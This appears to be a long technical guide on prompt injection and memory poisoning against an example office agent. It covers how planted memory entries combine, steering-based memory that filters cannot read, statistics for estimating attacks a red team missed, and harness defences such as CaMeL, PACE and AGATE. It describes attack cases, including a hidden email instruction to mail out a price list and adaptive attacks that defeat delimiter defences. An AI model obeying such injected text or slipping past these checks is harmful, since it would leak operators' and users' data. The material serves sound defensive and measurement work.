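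Attackers can also change their wording. The direction from tool outputs reduced the success rate from 85.1% to 8.5% for plain attacks, but only from 74.2% to 62.1% for attacks with concealed meaning. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded in 26.3% of runs without it and 27.4% with it.

### Several entries at once

Each test so far has involved one planted text, but the office agent's harness retrieves three entries at a time, and they can act together. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes how such effects might add up.

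The account uses log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of −4 mean a probability of about 0.02. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis, so it adds to the log-odds. Under this account, each example in the context is evidence for a concept, such as a certain personality, and the model becomes more likely to act in line with that concept as the evidence grows.

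Steering adds to the same total. In a linear probe, the quantity w·v + b is the log-odds. Replacing v with v + m·d increases it by m(w·d), a fixed amount whatever the text contains. Combining the two effects gives

log-odds = b + a·m + γN¹⁻ᵅ

where b is the starting value, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples in the context. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour. When α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before.

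They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including a psychopathic one, and up to 128 examples. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Two other small models gave similar results, but steering had no clear effect on a third, and the pattern did not hold under very strong steering. The experiments did not involve memory attacks, and a retrieved note is not the same as an example of answering in character. The account still helps show how harmless-looking entries could combine.

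Suppose the office agent starts with log-odds of −4 for treating a certain outsider as an approved recipient of client files, and each planted memory entry adds 0.9 (both numbers are invented).

| Planted entries in the context | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −3.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

One entry alone raises the probability by about 2 percentage points, but adding the fifth raises it by 22. A team that tested each entry alone and rejected any that raised the probability above 0.05 would accept all five.

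The limit of three entries helps because three planted entries give a probability of only 0.21. But the model also reads mail, web pages and project files, and two more texts supporting the same claim in the same session would bring the total to five. The constant 0.9 is also a simplification. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of entries (α = 0.5), five entries would add about 2.0 instead of 4.5, and the probability would be only 0.12. The attacker would then need 20 entries to raise the probability above 0.5.

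There are 200 × 199 × 198 ÷ 6 = 1,313,400 ways to choose three entries from the office agent's 200. At one test a second, checking them all would take about 15 days. Every new entry would add 19,900 combinations. The team would also have to repeat the tests for each kind of task, because an entry's effect depends on what the employee asks for.

Testing each memory entry alone can miss harm that entries cause together. One entry might say to send project schedules to the planning contact, and another might give a stranger's address as that contact's. Each would add almost nothing in its own test, but together they could send the schedules to a stranger. If the effects of entries simply added up, the team could test each of the 200 entries once and add the three largest effects to get the worst case. That sum would overestimate the worst case if each further entry counted for less, but it would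 miss entries that are harmful only in combination. Nobody has shown that a simple formula can replace tests of combinations.

### Memories that never become text

Some researchers have stored memories as activations. Earlier work stored an agent's experience of past tasks as steering vectors. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tried the same with facts and preferences on two small Qwen models.

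To store "I can't stand jazz music", the system runs the model twice on an ordinary follow-up, such as a request for new music, once with the statement and once with a reference in its place. It subtracts one set of activations from the other and saves the difference, called a shift, with a key that summarises the topic. In a later session, the system compares the conversation with the stored key. If they match closely enough, it adds the shift to the activations in three late layers, without putting the sentence about jazz in the new context.

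The memory was selective, since about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical to those without it. But replies used a stored fact properly at most 15% of the time, compared with 96 to 98% when the fact was in the context as text. With strong shifts, a model that had stored the name of the user's dog, Pepper, tended to repeat the name over and over. Jumle explains that attention normally recomputes a fact's effect for each question, whereas a stored shift is a fixed average that keeps only the effects common to every question.

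A stored preference could be reversed, depending on the reference used. For a dislike of jazz, using the opposite statement, from a jazz fan, moved replies away from jazz. Using the average of similar statements about other kinds of music cancelled out the part that meant dislike and left the part that meant jazz. With this average as the reference, stored dislikes moved replies towards the disliked thing by 0.38 on the smaller model and 0.37 on the larger, on a scale from −1 to 1. An honest user's prohibition could therefore become an inclination without any attacker. This is the same deviation that "reverse" prompted in the hazard study, but here there is no summary with a missing "not" for anyone to find.

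No text scan can read a store like this, because it contains only numbers. Specialised tools can recover a little of its content. When Jumle converted stored shifts into scores for vocabulary tokens, the word for the stored fact ranked near the top, but only in about the last sixth of the network. The same method might reveal the word "jazz" in a stored preference without showing whether the user wanted more of it or less.

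Chu's theorem applies directly here. A filter that reads the context receives the same tokens whether or not the harness adds a shift, so its alerts can't depend on the shift. Placing random words in the agent's inputs and searching the context for them would also miss this route. The team would have to find it by looking in the code for places where the harness changes activations. The team could still label each shift with its origin when the harness saves it.

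The office agent stores its memories as text, so it has no such interface. If the company switched to a harness with activation memory, the agent would gain a tenth entry point, and the team could learn nothing about it from the first nine.

### What a team can list, and how far to trust monitors

Besides the nine paths into the context, the team can list the directions it has measured. Each entry should give the model and its version, the layer and position, the channel, the texts used for training, the threshold and the false alarm rate. The channel is important because a correction for tool outputs did almost nothing against attacks through memory.

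Nobody has a complete list of the directions in a model's activations that matter. A probe covers one distinction researchers thought to look for, and an attack may depend on a different one or on a combination of several. A team can therefore say that it monitors for injected documents with a particular probe, but not that it monitors for every harmful internal state.

Specialists remain cautious about relying on such monitors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. One risk they discuss is false confidence based on partial understanding. Yu and colleagues use their own edits as a diagnostic, and recommend that operators of deployed systems combine controls inside the model with structured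 input handling and filters, then retest everything after a change to the model, the prompt template or the rest of the system. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise propose detection to supplement prevention and safeguards on the memory store.

Reading activations also requires control of the computers that run the model. If a provider runs the office agent's model, the company can't train or test a probe itself. Unless the provider supplies a probe and its test results, the team has no measured directions to list and should state this in its coverage claim.

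## Estimating what the search has missed

After listing interfaces, filling in hazard tables and tracing memory, the office agent's team still can't tell how much it has overlooked. Biologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest, and statisticians have developed ways to estimate how many species remain unseen from how often a search finds the same ones again. These methods also apply to attacks and interfaces, but they rely on assumptions that an attacker can break.

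### Kinds of attack seen only once

Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, makes 500 successful attacks on the office agent. The team classifies each attack by its technique and the exit it misuses, so forging an approval to get an email sent is one kind of attack. It finds 80 kinds, of which 25 appeared once and 10 appeared twice.

The missing mass is the probability that the next successful attack, drawn in the same way as the others, is of a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of observations:

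25 / 500 = 0.05, or 5%

This works because an attack removed at random from the 500 has a 5% chance of being one of the 25, the only attacks whose kind does not appear among the other 499. As Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one observation fewer.

According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), Fisher, Corbet and Williams had already used counts of rarely seen species to learn about the unseen part of an animal population. Alan Turing developed the estimator while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. In *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) add that Turing had a simple justification for it, which Good later forgot.

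Chang and colleagues also compare ways to put an interval around the estimate. A common one for the red team's figures is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(25 + 2 × 10) / 500

which gives 2.4% to 7.6%. This interval is approximate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are, and for 500 observations it allows an error of about 23 percentage points at 95% confidence. The missing mass could then be anything from 0 to 28%.

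Another formula, called Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds as about 25² / (2 × 10), or 31. The total would then be 111, of which the team has found 72%. The missing mass is only 5% because the unseen kinds are rare. Neither estimate accounts for how harmful an attack is, so one of the 31 could be an attack that copies the whole mailbox to a stranger.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the 500 attacks are independent draws from one unchanging source. Lee and Böhme used an automated search to find estimators with an average squared error roughly 80% of Good-Turing's, but their method requires the same assumption.

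### From fuzzers to users

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it. He treated each input as an animal and each path through the software as a species.

His main example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had been taken by exactly one input each, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was below 1 in a million. AFL had found no crashes, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also upper bounds on the chance that the next input would cause one.

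The estimated total was less steady. Applying the Chao1 formula to the counts at 12 hours gives about 6,370 paths, but the estimate after a week was 5,408, of which AFL had found 5,392.

Böhme states that the results hold only for inputs AFL could generate from its starting files. AFL also breaks the assumption of independent draws, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The estimates were still fairly accurate in most of his tests. One exception came ten minutes into the run, when a related formula predicted that AFL would have reached 71.7% of the library's statements five minutes later, but it had reached 83.3%.

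In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, applied the same ratio to reports from people who test software before its release. They treat each report as a random draw from future users. The number of defects reported only once, divided by the number of reports, gives an upper bound on the probability that a user meets a defect nobody has reported. A defect's frequency here depends on how people use the software rather than on how a machine picks inputs, as in Böhme's work.

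This upper bound holds only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the ratio averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%. But the ratio was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%. A company that wants 95% confidence also needs a confidence interval.

The bound also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If a sign-in failure stops 10% of testers, fixing it lets those people reach features they couldn't use before, and some may run into defects there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that these hidden defects can affect no more people than the sign-in failure did, but that limit of 10% could still be far above the earlier estimate.

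### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used the method since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a separate catch.

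Suppose one red team finds 40 kinds of attack on the office agent and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's kinds. If it finds half of all kinds, its own 30 must be half the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different kinds between them, so about 10 remain unseen. Correcting the estimate for small samples gives a total of 59.5. The usual variance formula, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through for a count of betting markets, gives a 95% interval of about 50 to 70 for the total, so anywhere from none to 20 kinds could remain unseen.

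The calculation assumes that the set of kinds stays the same during both searches and that the teams can tell when they have found the same one. It also assumes that the teams search independently and that no kind is harder to find than another. Red teams that read the same papers and use the same tools break the last two assumptions. Suppose the agent is vulnerable to 60 published kinds of attack and 500 others that neither team knows how to try. If the first team finds two thirds of the published kinds and the second independently finds half, they will find 40 and 30, with 20 in common. The estimate will be 60 when the true total is 560.

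Even when a search uses many tools, they can all miss the same items. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine scanners on 194 passwords and keys exposed in web applications. All nine missed 27 of them, which only manual analysis found.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how such failures affect the estimate. He used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from all of an agent's logs, in experiments where he knew the true number. In the main experiment, he interrupted two logging systems at the same time and also used a record of the environment's final state, which the interruption didn't affect. After he excluded 23 runs with integrity problems, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277. Without the final-state record, it contained the true count in only 10.

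Theodoro also simulated log losses that fell more heavily on actions that weren't visible in the final state. When the logs lost a fifth more of these actions, the interval contained the true count only 18.7% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an auditor who saw only the result couldn't have known it was unreliable.

Capture-recapture suits interfaces better than attacks, because a harness's interfaces don't change in response to the search. Suppose two engineers list the office agent's interfaces separately and find 14 and 12, with 11 in common. Both checked the external server's results but forgot its tool descriptions, so between them they found 15 of the 16 interfaces. The formula estimates a total of 15.3, which makes their combined list look complete. The engineers would be less likely to share an omission if one read the code while the other ran the agent with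 markers in its inputs.

### No successes in 300 attempts

A red team may also find nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

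Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a clean result like this is useful evidence about common failures but not about rare ones. A team needs 2,995 clean attempts to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1%. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts would find no failures 59% of the time.

Kaur also warns against miscounting trials. An expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run only one trial. If the red team's 300 attempts came from three such campaigns, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Results from fixed prompts can also be correlated. If the team wrote ten prompts from each template and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's rough correction would reduce the 300 attempts to about 158 and raise the per-attempt bound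 to 1.9%.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high. If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends the office agent 300 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how well the campaign distinguishes vulnerable systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is vulnerable fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur therefore recommends running the same procedure on a system known to be vulnerable, which few laboratories report doing, and estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable systems.

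### Merging and splitting kinds

The red team's missing mass of 5% depends on how it defines a kind. The team could count only techniques and ignore which exit an attack misused. If 20 of the 25 kinds seen once used techniques that also appeared elsewhere in the sample, only 5 kinds seen once would remain. The team could instead use a finer definition that also separates attacks by entry point. If each of the 10 kinds seen twice arrived once by mail and once through a web page, they would become 20 kinds seen once, raising the number seen once from 25 to 45. The table also includes the two extremes.

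| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt injection | 0 | 0% |
| Technique | 5 | 1% |
| Technique and exit | 25 | 5% |
| Technique, exit and entry point | 45 | 9% |
| Exact wording, all different | 500 | 100% |

The 500 attacks are the same in every row, so a company could get almost any figure it wanted by choosing the definition after seeing the results. The team should choose the definition before testing and base it on what the estimate is for. If one repair would stop a technique at every entry point, there is little reason to count it separately for each one.

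Estimates from published results can vary as widely, depending on what is counted. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 attacks on the same target. If each path counts as a separate kind of attack, at least 96 kinds appeared only once, and the estimated missing mass is at least 96%. Counting by the vulnerability exploited could give a much lower figure. *MobileCybench* (2026) describes one set of results as either 77 successful test configurations or 19 distinct vulnerabilities.

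Misjudging whether attempts succeeded also creates false kinds. *Agentic Security* (2026) considers a typical scorer that looks for certain phrases. It catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. If 5% of attempts really succeed, about six in seven reported successes are false. If 10 of the red team's 25 kinds seen once were false alarms, the missing mass would be 15/490, or 3.1%.

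False kinds also inflate a capture-recapture estimate, because the other team never finds them. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem with "ghost" animals created by laboratory errors. If each team's list contained five false kinds, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to 35 × 25 / 20, or about 44.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike beetles in a biologist's survey, attackers can find out which attacks a company has blocked. Suppose the company successfully blocks all 80 kinds that the red team found. Every successful attack after that is of a kind the red team missed, so the missing mass among successful attacks is 100%, although the red team estimated it at 5%.

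Attackers also share methods. A technique the red team saw once in 500 successes could become the most common one within days if somebody published it. The company would then learn little more from a thousand copies of the published attack than from one, since the copies aren't independent.

Robustness tests with fixed attacks have often failed for this reason. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks chosen to suit each defence, and improved using the results of earlier attempts, had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

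Two of the 12 defenses change how the harness presents outside text. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate outside text from trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in a competition with over 500 entrants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

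The gap in success rates between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller with newer models. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 scenarios. A fixed attack succeeded in four, and their adaptive attacker, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, succeeded in six.

The red team also distorts the estimates when it adapts. If it keeps reusing what worked, it will see the same kinds of attack many times and few kinds only once. The estimated missing mass will then be low because the search is narrow, even if many other kinds exist.

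*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods on GPT-OSS-20B, giving each the same number of queries. Human experts found 12 vulnerabilities, an earlier automated method found 23, and the paper's own method, which had to keep its attacks varied, found 47. It was still finding new vulnerabilities after the others had levelled off. When a search stops producing new findings, the system may therefore still have vulnerabilities which that search is unable to find.

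### When success rates can be compared

Companies often report an attack success rate instead of an estimate of what they missed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates can be validly compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first figure came from generating 392 responses per harmful request, of which only the most promising was judged, while the second came from a single response per request. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

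Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without disguising them, and generated 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, their judge rated at least one response a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Much of that method's apparent success could therefore have come from repeated attempts.

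Some of the requests in that study weren't harmful either, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answered it would count as unsafe without breaking any sensible rule.

Errors by the judge can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In one of their examples, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it raises more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. To compare two versions of the office agent, its team should use the same attacks and number of attempts for both, and check the judge's errors on each version separately.

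### Success rate and technique coverage

A high success rate can come from one technique that works repeatedly. Damianakis and Psounis therefore report technique coverage, the share of techniques in a published list that produced at least one successful attack. Their list, PIAtlas, has 34 techniques. Their system, AutoPI, has a model write an attack for every entry in a more detailed version of the list, then rework the attacks that fail.

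The table shows results on the model Qwen3.6-35B for two ways of running AutoPI and for two other attackers, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill. The success rates are for similar computing budgets, but the technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Techniques that succeeded, out of 34 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the list | 31 | 42.9% |
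| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 20 | 68.2% |

Climbing the Hill succeeded about twice as often as AutoPI's run through the list, but with ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model only on those attacks might leave it exposed to other attacks.

AutoPI has an advantage because it builds its attacks from the same list that defines the score. Damianakis and Psounis had the successful attacks labelled by their text alone, ignoring the attacker's intent, and also compared equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI still led, with an average of 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. A measure of variety that didn't use the list gave a less clear result, with PIMiner equal or ahead when they included all scenarios.

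Technique coverage can't show how many techniques are missing from the list, because the labellers could only choose from its 34 labels. AutoPI's run through the list found 31 techniques and the other attackers together found 28, with 25 in common. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 31 × 28 / 25, or about 34.7. This is very close to the list's 34, but the estimate can't account for techniques outside the list, since neither search could have revealed them.

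A single success doesn't show that a technique has been fully explored either. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

### What an estimate supports

The red team's result for the office agent supports an estimate that, if the same process produced more successful attacks on this version of the agent, about 5% would be of kinds it hasn't produced before. The estimate should be accompanied by the definition of a kind, the number of attacks and the interval of 2.4% to 7.6%. It applies only to this search process, this version of the system and the red team as the attackers. If the company changes the model, connects another server or blocks the known attacks, it needs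 a new sample.

The company would need a sample of real attackers' attacks to draw conclusions about them. Its incident reports are a biased sample because they leave out successful attacks that nobody noticed. The estimate also becomes harder as models improve and fewer attacks succeed. Six successes against Claude Haiku 5.5 are enough to show that the model is vulnerable, but too few for a useful estimate of missing mass.

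A high estimate is a good reason to continue, because it means the team's search is still finding new kinds of attack, but a low estimate is a weaker reason to stop. Before accepting a low estimate, the team could search with a different method, such as using human experts after an automated tool, and check whether the new findings fit the estimate.

Outsiders can rarely make these calculations from what companies publish. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how far the trials depended on one another.

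## Limiting what the agent can do so that the list closes

Nobody can list every text that might mislead the office agent, and an estimate of what a search missed can't rule out the next attack. But a misleading text does harm only through its effects, and the harness carries out nearly all of those. The team can therefore list the effects the harness permits and have the harness check each one, regardless of what the model has read.

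### Seven checks for 63 paths

The cautious graph of the office agent has 63 paths, and each ends at one of the seven exits. Seven checks, one at each exit, would cover them all. If the company added the calendar tool, the agent would gain 17 paths but need only one more check.

This works only if every action of a given kind must pass a check that nothing can bypass, a property called complete mediation. The office agent lacks this property. The employee approves every message sent with the mail tool, but a shell command could send one without that tool or edit the memory store directly. To close these routes, the team could run shell commands in a sandbox that has no network access and can change only the project files. The table shows one possible set of rules.

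| Exit | Effect the harness permits |
|---|---|
| Reply | Plain text to the employee, with no images that load from the web |
| Sent mail | A message whose recipient may read everything in it, once the employee has approved its exact text and recipient |
| Requested web address | An address that contains no private data |
| Written file | A change to a project file, but not to the instruction file |
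| Shell command | A program in the sandbox, once the employee has approved the exact command |
| Memory write | An entry labelled with its origin |
| Argument to the external server | Data the company has agreed to share with the firm that runs the server |

A hazard study can supply rules like these. Doshi and colleagues argue that software independent of the agent should enforce them, because a model might not follow a rule in its instructions.

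*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) sets out further conditions. Untrusted text must not reach the model until the check has allowed the agent to read it. If the model requests several calls at once, the harness must check them one at a time. Outsiders must not be able to observe a refusal, because an error message that repeats the refused request could disclose private data.

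The wording of an approval also matters, because if the employee's approval unlocks the mail tool for any one message, an injected request can use it before the intended message is sent. Dongol proves that approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the message may still learn whether a private value matches its text.

### One mail, from arrival to refusal

Some of the rules in the table depend on where data came from and who may read it. Information flow control records these facts as labels and carries the labels along as the agent uses the data. If the agent computes z from x and y, then

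sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A summary of a stranger's email and a company file has both as sources, and only people allowed to read both may read the summary.

Suppose a supplier emails to ask for a delivery date, and the employee tells the office agent to reply. The email also contains a hidden instruction to send the company's price list to another address.

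1. The harness fetches the mail and labels its text as coming from an outsider.
2. The agent opens the delivery schedule, which staff and the supplier may read. Because of the hidden line, it also opens the price list, which only staff may read.
3. The model requests a mail to the address in the hidden line, with the price list attached.
4. The harness looks up the labels. The recipient's address came from an outsider, and the attachment is for staff only.
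5. The harness refuses the request because the recipient may not read the attachment. The employee never gets an approval request that they might accept by mistake.
6. The model then requests the answer to the supplier. The supplier's address is in the company's address book, and the supplier may read the schedule, so the harness passes the message to the employee for approval.

The difficulty is in step 4, because the model wrote both requests after reading the mail, the schedule and the price list in one context, and any of them could have influenced any word. If the harness applies the labels of the whole context to everything the model writes, the answer to the supplier also counts as staff-only, and the harness blocks it too. If the harness labels each argument separately, it needs a way to trace each argument's source. The main designs differ in how they handle this labeling problem.

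### Withdrawing tools after the first untrusted text

The simplest design, which Dongol calls a fence, treats the whole context as untrusted as soon as it contains any untrusted text. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call.

Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection never lets an outsider tell apart two values of the private data that no input to the reference agent would let them tell apart. The classical definition, noninterference, is stricter. It requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data, which would rule out a calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when its user is free. A computer-checked proof shows that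 a fence makes the agent secure by Dongol's definition for every plan, as long as each injection causes a single call and the points at which the model follows injections don't depend on private data or on earlier refusals.

The theorem doesn't cover the office agent as it stands, because it applies to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, and the office agent's model chooses each call as it goes. The office agent's memory store also carries outside text from one session to the next, which violates another assumption. The company could treat every retrieved entry as untrusted, but then the harness would withdraw the tools at the start of nearly every task.

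Even without a memory store, an agent whose fence covers the mail tool can't answer an email it has just read. Dongol doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, and points out that a harness that refused every call would also count as secure, so a team has to test usefulness separately. A security result for one set of tools also doesn't carry over to another. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent is secure with only a mailbox or only a web tool, but leaks data when it has both.

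### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. One model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes its plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks every tool call against a policy.

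For the supplier's mail, the plan would extract the order number, look up its delivery date in the schedule and send the date to the supplier. The hidden line reaches only the second model, and the plan has no step that opens the price list. The line could still make the second model extract the wrong order number, so the policy has to limit what the agent may send even when the plan is sound.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a step. The choice of branch can still leak information. In Dongol's example, a plan sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the second model's answer. Both numbers are harmless, so every message passes the check, but an injection can make the choice depend on private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close this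 gap, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialists. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They set no policies on the data passed to tools, so the reduction comes from separating the plan alone. Part of the difficulty is that the first model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. Some requests are also hard to plan in advance. If an employee tells the agent to "do whatever this mail asks", the plan depends on what the mail contains.

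On a separate set of attacks, the success rate averaged 12.9% across the five models without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its result does not measure how much CaMeL helped.

Policies on data can also block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that finds Bob's address in a channel's messages and sends him the time of a meeting. If a rule requires recipients to come from a trusted source, the system blocks this plan even when the address is Bob's. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks, and CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, completed 51. Both systems blocked 17 tasks, and 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model might fix those 22 failures.

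CaMeLoT checks the agent's whole plan, which is a program, before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every possible route through them. This can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies this way. Some of the rest depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can open a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those during the run.

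### Checking each call as it happens

Two other systems let the model read untrusted text and choose its actions as it goes, and check each call just before it runs.

*PACE* describes a system with two checks. The first follows recorded links to see whether protected or untrusted data could reach an unsafe effect. The second determines whether the user's own request authorises the specific effect, and nothing the model writes can extend what the user has authorised. If both checks accept a call and the harness carries out their decision exactly, a theorem guarantees that no recorded chain from protected data to an unsafe effect can complete at that call. The guarantee requires complete labels and a record of every link. It doesn't cover text the model has rewritten in its own words, or effects hidden inside a tool.

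The researchers tested a looser version than the one in the theorem, in which a call blocked by the first check can be restored if the second check authorises it. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate of the most effective group of attacks fell from 100% to 8.1%, while task success fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. With CaMeL, the attack success rate was 36.1% and task success was 57.0%. That attack success rate is far higher than the 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues found, but they used different models and attacks and reported an average instead of the result for the worst group.

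Across the full benchmarks, PACE never lowered task success by more than three points. On a smaller sample from one benchmark, however, task success halved, from 66.7% to 33.3%, so a team needs to measure the loss on its own tasks. On an AgentDojo sample, either of PACE's checks alone stopped every attack. Task success fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with only the check on data paths, which blocks every route that data might have taken, and to 64.6% with only the check on authority, which is based on what the user authorised.

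In AGATE, a system by Zhang and colleagues, authority comes from the company that operates the agent, which declares the tools the agent may use. A user's approval covers one exact set of arguments and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of text the agent has read and compares them with what the agent is about to send. No language model takes part in the decision, so an injection can't get a call allowed by persuading a model.

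Zhang and colleagues do not prove that AGATE catches every harmful sequence. In one test with a simulated deletion tool, AGATE refused the agent's request to delete a mailbox but allowed a later request after the agent reworded the arguments. AGATE also refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. In five of the eight refusals, the agent had a legitimate reason to reuse text it had read, and two others were false matches on file names. The researchers counted refusals rather than failed tasks, so the full effect on the agent's work is unknown.

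### What restrictions do in existing harnesses

Most companies will use the restrictions their harness already has. Zhu and colleagues, who surveyed which harnesses have which mechanisms, also tested nine of those mechanisms in six coding harnesses. They ran 2,500 trials on 23 tasks, all with the model GLM-5.2. Each task had automatic checks for parts of the requested work and for harmful effects. The percentages below are shares of those checks, not of trials, and cover only harnesses that the researchers could test both with and without the restriction.

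| Restriction | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Task success without it | Task success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
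| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
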